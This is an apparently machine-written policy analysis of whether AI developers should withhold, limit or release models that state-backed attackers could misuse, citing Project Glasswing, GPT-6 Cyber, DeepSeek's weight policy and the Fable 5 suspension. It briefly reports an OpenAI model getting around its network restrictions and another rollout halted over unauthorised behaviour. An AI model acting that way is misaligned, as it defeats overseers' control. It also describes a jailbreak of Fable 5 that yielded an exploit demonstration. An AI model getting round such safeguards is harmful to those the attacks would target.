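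Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that one firm's restraint leads the other four to withhold as well. Withholding then prevents an expected 0.23 deaths a year, over twice the 0.1 in the firm's own calculation. Suppose instead that by releasing and staying in front, the firm would persuade its rivals to adopt safeguards that prevent 5 per cent of the 6.4 deaths a year that the five models add. Releasing would then be slightly better, preventing 0.32 deaths a year. But if the safeguards worked mainly against novices, as many existing ones do, they would prevent far fewer deaths from state-backed attacks, and withholding would be better.

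## Should a developer withhold the model, limit access, or release it and disclose the risk?

A developer that has counted the attackers its safeguards were not built to stop, and found the total risk too high, can act without waiting for rivals or governments. It can withhold the model, offer it only to vetted customers, or release it and disclose which attackers the safeguards won't stop. Withholding is the most effective option against a state-backed attacker and release with disclosure is the least, but withholding also takes the most away from ordinary users.

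### Withholding the model

A developer that withholds a model finishes training it but offers it to nobody outside the company. The developer doesn't need to tell novices from weapons programmes, because neither can open an account. In the running example, withholding prevents the 6.5 expected deaths a year that release would have added, except any that attackers cause by switching to a rival's model.

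When a developer withholds a model, the weights still sit on its computers. A government that would have bought a subscription must now steal them, which takes a much larger operation, so fewer governments will try. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, and has dealt with over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. That is a lot of work, but it also suggests how much needed fixing. If a developer withholds a model but guards it poorly, amateurs can't get it, but the states the developer was worried about still can.

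A developer that withholds a model will usually keep using it internally. OpenAI's staff can connect internal models to the internet, Slack and the company's code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a policy OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk. In the headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, internal use comes under alignment tests and monitoring, and misuse appears only under external deployment. But an employee secretly working for a foreign government could misuse the model from inside, and might have access to abilities that no customer has. In 2025, Anthropic excluded such employees from the threats its security standard covers. It has since introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on later ones, but the wait is meant to slow self-improvement, not to keep out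 spies.

Holding models back hurts a developer's business. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September after one of them got around its network restrictions, and said the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Neither company was responding to misuse, but a developer that held a model back because of state-backed attackers would face similar losses.

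Withholding a model also deprives the public of its benefits. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, argues that a model able to help with legitimate virology experiments can probably also help make harmful pathogens, so a developer can't minimise the risk and maximise the usefulness at once. In cybersecurity, withholding a model completely might even help hostile states, because the flaws it could have found for defenders would stay in their software until somebody else builds a similar model and looks for them. The case for withholding is stronger in biology, where a head start helps defenders less.

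A short delay can be better than either releasing at once or never releasing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would save 8 lives a year, and that the developer thinks misuse by states is equally likely to add 1 death a year or 11. Releasing now would save an expected net 2 lives a year. If two months of tests would show which figure is right, the developer could release the model if the figure is 1, saving a net 7 lives a year, and withhold it if the figure is 11. That averages 3.5 lives a year, or about 2.9 in the first year because of the delay. The gain comes entirely from learning how much harm states would do, so two months of testing with novices would not help here.

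No company has clearly withheld a finished model from everyone because of misuse. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but because of the model's own unauthorised behaviour, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The closest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public but gave to selected organisations.

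### Limiting access: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Its reason, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, was that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. This reason applies less obviously to states, which employ some of the most skilled humans. But even a state's best hackers can examine only so much code in a year, and the model would let them examine far more.

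Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners were to use the model for defence. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

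Two months later Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an organisation could join only if a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic, and it had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

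The importance test selects defenders who can do the most good, but also organisations that hostile states most want to break into. A state-backed group that gets inside a partner's network might find the model there. The security requirements therefore matter more than the importance test for keeping out excluded attackers.

Vetting removes the trick that worked in 2025, when the group behind the Claude Code espionage campaign claimed to work for a security firm. To get Mythos Preview, the group would have needed to control a real organisation that Anthropic had approved, or steal a login from one. A capable intelligence service could do either, but it would take time, and stealing a login might expose the service.

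Each new partner gives attackers another way in. Suppose a state has a 1 per cent chance each year of quietly getting into any one partner's account, and that the chances are independent. With 50 partners, it has about a 40 per cent chance of getting into at least one account, and with 200, about 87 per cent. To keep the chance at 40 per cent with 200 partners, Anthropic's requirements would have to cut the chance for each partner to a quarter of 1 per cent. These assumptions are crude, and an intruder might lose access within days, but the risk clearly rises with the number of partners. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and a list that long could not keep out a determined government.

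The benefit to defenders was large. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic described checking, reporting and repairing them as the bottleneck, so many were presumably still open. Repairs protect against every attacker, including states, but anyone who steals a partner's list could exploit the flaws not yet repaired. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to make repairs.

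#### The public version

In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such cyber abilities. Later that month it released Fable 5, the Mythos 5 model with extra classifiers. The release is consistent with that statement because Fable's safeguards block or limit its help in risky areas, so defenders who use it don't get the full abilities either.

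Anthropic has kept this arrangement, apart from an interruption that the US government ordered. It offers the unrestricted version to vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through two verification programmes, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Ordinary users seem to lose little from the restrictions. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. Biologists and security researchers who fail the vetting lose much more.

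The public version weakens the access limits against attackers the safeguards weren't built to stop. Before June, a state-backed group that couldn't pass the vetting had to steal the model or get into a partner's account. Now it can also open a Fable account, which gives access to the same model behind classifiers, and look for a jailbreak. The protection against states is therefore only as good as those classifiers, which Anthropic never claimed would stop a state.

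Anthropic's monitoring of approved customers also has a gap. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers in its cyber programme already had agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data, and they can keep these agreements for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data on the customer's own servers. If a state got into one of those accounts before then, Anthropic would have less evidence to work from.

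### Limiting access: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached a similar decision through a formal threshold. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, names GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This definition covers what the model can do and doesn't specify an attacker, so it doesn't exclude states the way a threshold about science graduates does.

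OpenAI released Astra but held back its most advanced cyber functions. Only a small group of testers would get them, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026). In August, OpenAI had split Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers and given the higher one a more advanced cybersecurity model, according to *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026).

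In November OpenAI offered a specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the higher tier for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". OpenAI now requires stricter identity and account security from these customers, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often for requests involving high-risk behaviour.

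OpenAI's demonstration shows why it matters whether states can get access to a model. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and 948 possible ones in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per possible flaw. A government with access to the model could easily afford such a search.

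Reports differ on how many of the flaws had been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the owners of the affected software had patched all of them. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* says that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun issuing fixes, and that OpenAI had given Linux developers data on 304 critical findings. It also reports that OpenAI has seen more attempts at misuse, including by malicious cyber groups and by groups trying to copy its models. This is OpenAI's own account, but it suggests that determined attackers still think the hosted models are worth the effort.

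Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak's lower tier, which is meant for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. They have a point, since a defender who follows the rules has to wait for approval and an attacker doesn't. But defenders can download those open models too, and Casper estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months, so attackers who rely on them have weaker tools. The complaint is strongest for small organisations that can't get approval and can't run a large model themselves.

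### DeepSeek's conditions for withholding the weights

A developer that normally lets people download its models can withhold the download and still sell access. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became popular by publishing its weights, set out conditions for doing this on 3 December 2026. The 12-page policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek gives a model a separate level for each danger:

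- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek must compare the risk with its "red lines", test the model without guardrails, prefer safeguards that still work after release, and get approval from its ethics committee. It must also consider releasing the model in stages.
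- **L3:** the model is at or beyond the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

If DeepSeek can't show the margin, it may delay the model, substitute another version or limit some abilities, Inc. Russia reports. It could still offer the model through its website because it assesses downloads and hosted services separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

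The choice matters for state-backed attackers because a weapons programme that downloads the weights can run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw it. Casper estimates that retraining an open model to remove its refusals, or to sharpen a harmful ability, costs a few thousand dollars at most, and says that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already hosts about 15,000 such uncensored versions. Testing a model without guardrails is therefore the right way to assess the risk from strong attackers. Alibaba and Tencent have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of models they publish, but a government could afford to try to train those abilities back in.

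DeepSeek's red lines may still exclude some attackers. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that they follow a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that defines each line by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the ability that enables it. If a red line specifies individuals as the source, a model could be far from crossing it while helping a government a great deal. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement, so outsiders would find it hard to check how close a model is to one.

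A model's level also depends on what other models are available. If a careless rival published the weights of a very dangerous model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would drop to L1, where it needs no red-line analysis. DeepSeek says its risk estimates will record each model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, which could catch small increases that add up to a large one. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from inside the company, though it may invite outside experts.

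Some developers read the document as a sign that DeepSeek might stop publishing its weights. By 4 December it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, 观察者网 reported. 观察者网 gives no reason for the removal, so it isn't clear whether DeepSeek still intends to follow the policy.

### Releasing the model and disclosing the risk

A developer can also release the model and tell outsiders which attackers its safeguards may fail to stop. Anthropic does some of this in its system cards, which describe individual models, and in its Risk Reports, which it says quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Since a policy change in April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic had already added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons.

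Anthropic's most candid statement about attackers its safeguards were not built to stop is in the card for Mythos 5, where it concedes that a determined state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities. This gives a health ministry reason to worry about state programmes that use AI. But Anthropic gave no figure for the risk from states, so the ministry can't tell how much likelier an epidemic has become or how many years it has to prepare. An estimate of the total risk from all deployed models would help more if Anthropic broke it down by type of attacker.

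Anthropic's June forecast about rivals' cyber models was more useful to the people it warned, because Anthropic identified the danger, gave a period of 6 to 12 months, and advised finding and repairing flaws faster in the meantime. Disclosure can also come too late for anyone to prepare. When Anthropic revealed in a Risk Report that its biological classifiers hadn't run on its contractors' traffic, the lapse had already lasted about eleven months.

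Publishing a warning doesn't reduce the risk until somebody acts on it. In the earlier example, a government had a 90 per cent chance of knowing about the danger, and its action cut the total from 6.5 deaths a year to 5.2, against a limit of 5. If full disclosure raised that chance to 100 per cent and changed nothing else, the total would fall only to 5.06, which is still over the limit. If disclosure also raised the chance that officials accepted the problem as theirs from 50 to 60 per cent, the total would fall to about 4.8. A developer that relies on disclosure should therefore check whether anybody responds, and most of the effort lies in getting a response.

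Disclosure may also help attackers. Anthropic published the result of its planning exercise, in which generalists using Mythos 5 mostly beat specialists. That result might encourage a weapons programme that can't recruit specialists. The programme could have learned this by experimenting with public models, but publication saved it the effort. Giving the details only to officials would reduce this problem, although the public would then have to trust the published conclusion. If the developer says nothing, a state that tests the model privately would know how useful it is, but the people trying to stop that state would not.

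Telling people about a risk also doesn't mean they have agreed to it. Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share sale warned investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", the Harvard Gazette reports. An investor who dislikes that risk can decline to buy shares, but the public usually can't avoid the harm from misuse. Someone who has never used Claude can't opt out of an epidemic, even if she has read every system card. People might be said to agree through their governments, but the developer's own government can't speak for people in other countries, and publication alone doesn't show that any government has agreed.

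Still, disclosure can change what the developer does. A company that must publish its estimate of the risk of misuse by states must first make one, and employees, directors and journalists can then ask why it went ahead. Most models are released with much less disclosure. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek has promised to include a summary of its test results and its reasons for release with every model, and it commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its recent models independently.

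### Which choice each principle favours

The table below uses invented numbers. Novices add 0.5 expected deaths a year, and the limit is 5. Excluded attackers add either 2 or 6. Limiting access costs the company £25 million a year. Where it works on excluded attackers, it prevents two-thirds of the harm they would do, but it won't work if, for instance, they can steal the weights or control an approved customer. Withholding the model costs £500 million a year. The second column of choices uses the reasonable-practicability test with a factor of 10. "Release" always means release with disclosure.

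| Excluded attackers add | Does limiting access work on them? | Limit on total risk | Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable | Leaving the harm to a government | Counting only what rivals don't already offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deaths a year | Yes | Release | Limit access | Release | Release |
| 2 deaths a year | No | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 6 deaths a year | Yes | Limit access | Limit access | Limit access until a government can prevent a quarter of the harm | Release if an equal model is free to download, otherwise limit access |
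| 6 deaths a year | No | Withhold | Release | Withhold until a government can prevent a quarter of the harm | Release if an equal model is free to download, otherwise withhold |

The principles disagree most in the bottom row, where the release breaks the limit but, as in the earlier example, withholding costs too much for the reasonable-practicability test to require it. In the top row, the total of 2.5 is well within the limit, but limiting access would save enough lives to justify its £25 million cost, so the test requires it.

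A developer often won't know whether the excluded attackers would add 2 deaths or 6, so limiting access is a sensible place to start. The developer can widen access as it learns more, as Anthropic did when it went from about 50 partners to about 200. It can't restrict access to weights that people have already downloaded.

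## Can release be made conditional on government coordination?

A developer that limits access because of state-backed attackers could wait to widen it until a government has agreed to act against them. How much safer this makes the release depends on what the government then does, since officials can take part in a release without making attacks harder.

### Six kinds of coordination

The weakest form of coordination is notice, in which the developer tells a government that a model is coming and what it can do. This takes little effort and gives intelligence agencies time to look for foreign interest in the model. But notice alone doesn't stop attackers, and in the earlier example the total risk stayed over the limit even when the government was certain to know of the danger.

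In joint testing, government scientists test the model before release. Some of them may know about foreign weapons programmes from classified work, and so could judge how much the model would help a trained team, which trials with novices can't show. Their results help the developer account properly for attackers the safeguards were not built to stop, but testing doesn't hinder those attackers until somebody acts on the results.

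Sharing threat intelligence can help developers cut off particular attackers. An intelligence agency may know that a university laboratory is a cover for a weapons programme, and a developer that learns this can close accounts that looked innocent. The developer can also tell the agency what its own monitoring finds. Both depend on the model staying on the developer's servers. Agencies will sometimes prefer to keep quiet, because a sudden ban could alert a foreign government that somebody is watching.

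Giving defenders time to patch works even if no one identifies the attacker. The developer should base the length of that time on the progress of repairs rather than a fixed number of days. Using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners found flaws faster than software owners could repair them, so a fixed period could end with many known flaws unrepaired.

American nuclear operators and their government have agreed which attackers each is responsible for. Under a similar agreement for AI, a government would state in writing which attackers it will deal with, and the developer would be responsible for the rest. In the example, there was only an even chance that the government had accepted its share. If it certainly had, and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 5.2 to 3.9 expected deaths a year, under the limit of 5. But a signed agreement doesn't guarantee that the government will do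 the work, so the developer would need to know what the government plans to do before using the lower figure.

With formal approval, the government decides whether the release goes ahead. Approval by itself prevents no attacks, but it gives the decision to people who have access to the intelligence and a better claim than a company to accept a risk on the public's behalf. If those officials consider only novices, or only whether the classifiers hold up, their decision still leaves out the attackers the safeguards were not built to stop.

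### What governments do in late 2026

The US and UK governments already test some models before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the weeks before launching Claude Fable 5, the company had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thinks somebody eventually will. A few weeks of failed attempts are weak evidence that the safeguards would hold against an intelligence service that can keep trying for years.

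The main American scheme comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Trump told agencies to form a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but it creates a review window that the government manages, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out.

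The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that greatly helped a pathogen programme but had ordinary hacking ability wouldn't count as a covered model. The order also doesn't make any agency responsible for state-backed users. Trump did tell the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution is little threat to foreign intelligence officers who stay in their own country.

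The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the text on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). The largest companies met officials at the White House in August, while smaller ones were unhappy about the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

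It makes sense to keep the benchmark itself secret, just as it makes sense to keep secret the details of the attackers that nuclear operators must prepare for. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the operators' duties, so outsiders can at least see that the rules cover trained, armed teams. Without a published framework, outsiders can't tell which attackers American officials consider when they test a model.

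#### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

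All four duties fall on the companies. An analysis in the National Law Review explains that the signatories didn't name a supervising agency, set penalties, say who qualifies as an auditor or require anyone to publish the results. They also didn't agree on a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it is still unclear what government supervision would look like in practice.

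The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If the company intended them only to stop novices, they could pass the audit even if they would not stop a weapons programme. The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company that signed this will find it harder to argue that preventing state-backed misuse of its model is the government's job.

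#### Europe

The European Commission has clearer legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the Act's main test for systemic risk. The Commission can evaluate a model and ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

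The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance. It could press a developer to count misuse by state-backed attackers, but it couldn't take over the job of stopping them, because the EU's member states control their own armed forces and main intelligence services.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump's June order, the US government intervened directly in a release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June it received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented and reported that a US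 official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

The letter cited national security but gave no specific reason. Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak. On 30 June, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller explanation. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

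If that account is complete, the government shut down a model over something attackers could already do without it. But the account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Officials may also have had intelligence they couldn't share about foreign interest in the model. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could misuse advanced models. Developers' safeguards are least likely to stop attackers of this kind.

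On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on releases of these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had declined to require approval.

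The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises export controls that the administration placed on an unnamed leading AI company "earlier this year". It almost certainly means this episode. Cato complains that officials gave little or no justification, which matches Anthropic's account of the letter, and Bloomberg described the June order as unprecedented, which rules out an earlier case. Cato also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, threatened to use such controls again.

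The suspension was a crude way to keep out state-backed attackers. A ban based on nationality would have shut out millions of harmless foreigners, but not a foreign agent with convincing American documents. Turning the models off kept hostile states from using them, but it also stopped the defenders who were repairing software with Mythos 5. The new classifier closed one narrow route, and a state could look for others.

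Anthropic's later promises were probably more useful against these attackers than the suspension. It promised to give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and join the new clearinghouse. Lutnick's letter, as Reuters reported it, listed what Anthropic would do but didn't commit the government to stopping anyone.

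The government's earlier testing hadn't kept the model from being stopped either. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Evidently nobody had decided in advance which findings would justify stopping the model. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the result a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went.

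### Proposals for closer coordination

Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where government and companies would pool what they know about threats. She argues that they already have ways to share information about cyberattacks but nothing comparable for biology, where the most useful intelligence is highly classified. She expects that models will soon be close to giving substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Several think tanks have made similar proposals. Such a centre would help developers find particular attackers, but even if its members shared everything they knew, each could still expect another to act.

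OpenAI has put more emphasis on strengthening defenders. In April it published a cybersecurity plan whose five pillars include coordination between government and industry. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) added $1 billion for subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. A water company that repairs its systems with this help is safer from states as well as criminals. The money doesn't address biological weapons, and it isn't a condition for releasing any model.

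OpenAI also published a blueprint for federal regulation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits and tests for severe risks, depend on methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. A release condition that relied on the same tests would have the same problem.

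*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November, would have the government do most of the work of setting standards. Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards for each level, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear sites and health officials sort dangerous pathogens. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and test whether the safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse.

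Making release conditional on government coordination would stop developers from choosing their own thresholds. But the agencies could still require safeguards that stop only amateurs. To cover more capable attackers, they would need to state, for each level, which attackers the company must stop and who deals with the rest.

Others want legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, joined other organisations in asking the Senate to let government, not companies, set binding standards. Senator Maria Cantwell wants a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers' policies keep catastrophic risk acceptable. A policy that considered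 only misuse by novices would probably have trouble passing this assessment, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts from the same harm thresholds as California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

California may move sooner. In November, an expert group recommended independent testing at every stage of development and giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

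Trump would probably veto binding federal rules. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and the Democrats will have 56 and at least 250. For now, a developer that makes release conditional on government coordination has to work with officials who have no duty to respond.

### Objections to waiting for a government

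A developer that hands the release decision to a government may find that no agency has accepted it. The Cato Institute complains that nobody in government is clearly responsible for judging whether companies keep their promises, and that no threshold defines failure. If the developer releases without an answer, nobody may be dealing with the state-backed attackers, but if it waits for one, it gives a veto to officials who never asked for it. The developer can avoid both problems by keeping the decision and treating the government's answer as evidence about the risk.

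Political pressure is a more serious problem, and it can work in either direction. Cato worries that a president could call a model dangerous to punish a company whose politics he disliked. Michael has said that the administration would probably use export controls against a company that didn't "cooperate". But Trump has also bristled at anything that might hold back the industry, the Associated Press reports, so officials could be under pressure to clear a model they ought to stop. Policy can also change quickly. Trump signed the June order after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

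A developer can limit this pressure by asking officials for facts rather than permission. It can ask how much the model would help a trained team, whether any state is trying to use the model, and what the government will do about that. Politicians can distort those answers too, but a court or an inspector with clearance can check them later. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. That would help most if the law also let companies appeal.

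OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had a narrower complaint. His company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". An agency that knows which firms are fronts for foreign intelligence can help by vetoing names on a company's customer list. It has less reason to write the list itself, and doing so would let it reward political allies.

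People in many countries use a model that one government has cleared. The UK's institute had helped test Fable 5, but the American order cut off British users too. Clearance can also leave foreigners exposed, since an epidemic started with a model's help would spread beyond the country that approved the release. Officials in Washington may care less about attacks on people elsewhere, and won't treat their own programmes as a threat. A developer could share the same test results with several governments and ask each what it would do. The developer should then subtract from its estimate of the harm from release only what each government would prevent, wherever the victims live.

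Clearance by country also requires checking who users are and where they come from. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such checks would mostly burden ordinary users.

The last objection is that waiting helps rivals. Open models trail closed ones by four months on average, so a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of that lead, and companies that refuse to join a voluntary scheme lose no time. In the earlier example, holding the model back cost £500 million a year, so a 30-day wait would cost about £41 million if every sale were lost for good. The true cost should be lower, because officials can test the model while the developer finishes its own tests, and vetted customers can use it in the meantime. Recalling a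 model after release can be worse for the company. When the June order arrived, Anthropic said it was recalling a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### What a workable condition would specify

Anthropic's June commitments include government testing before a broad release, but they do not require the company to wait for officials to reply. A release condition would have to add that requirement and settle five details in advance.

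The first question is who signs the agreement. For hacking, the NSA's director already decides which models are covered and could say what the agency will do about foreign users. CAISI's scientists can sign off on test results, but they can't promise that an intelligence service will act. Biology has no obvious signatory, so a government would have to choose one. Whoever signs should speak for the whole government and say which later findings would make it withdraw its agreement. Otherwise another department could reverse the decision three days after launch.

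Both the developer and the government have to provide evidence. The developer should give the government the model with and without its safeguards, the results of tests with experts, and a list of the attackers it didn't design the safeguards to stop. The government should say which of those attackers it will deal with, how, and how much harm it expects to prevent. The figures and methods can stay classified, but the two sides should publish which attackers the government has agreed to deal with.

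They also need a shared way to judge jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on the ability they add, the range of attacks they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score 0 for added ability, since other models could do the same.

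The scale measures the risk from amateurs better than the risk from states. A jailbreak that unlocks everything but takes a team of specialists weeks to find might score 3, 3, 0 and 0, with the zeros for ease, while one that anybody can copy from a website scores 3 on all four. A weapons programme could use either. The Forum reduces this problem by letting the score for added ability set a minimum for the final rating, but officials judging the risk from states should ignore the two scores for ease.

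The June order's 30 days would be a reasonable deadline for testing hacking abilities, starting when officials have both the model and the documents. Officials could extend it once if they give written reasons. Tests of biological abilities that involve trained scientists may take longer, and a developer could keep access limited until those tests are done.

Finally, the developer has to decide beforehand how it will respond to each possible answer. The table uses the earlier figures, in which novices add 0.5 expected deaths a year, states add 6, the limit is 5, and restricting access prevents two-thirds of the harm from states.

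| The government's answer by the deadline | Expected deaths a year after a full release | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts the job and shows that it can prevent a third of the harm from states | 4.5 | Releases the model to everyone |
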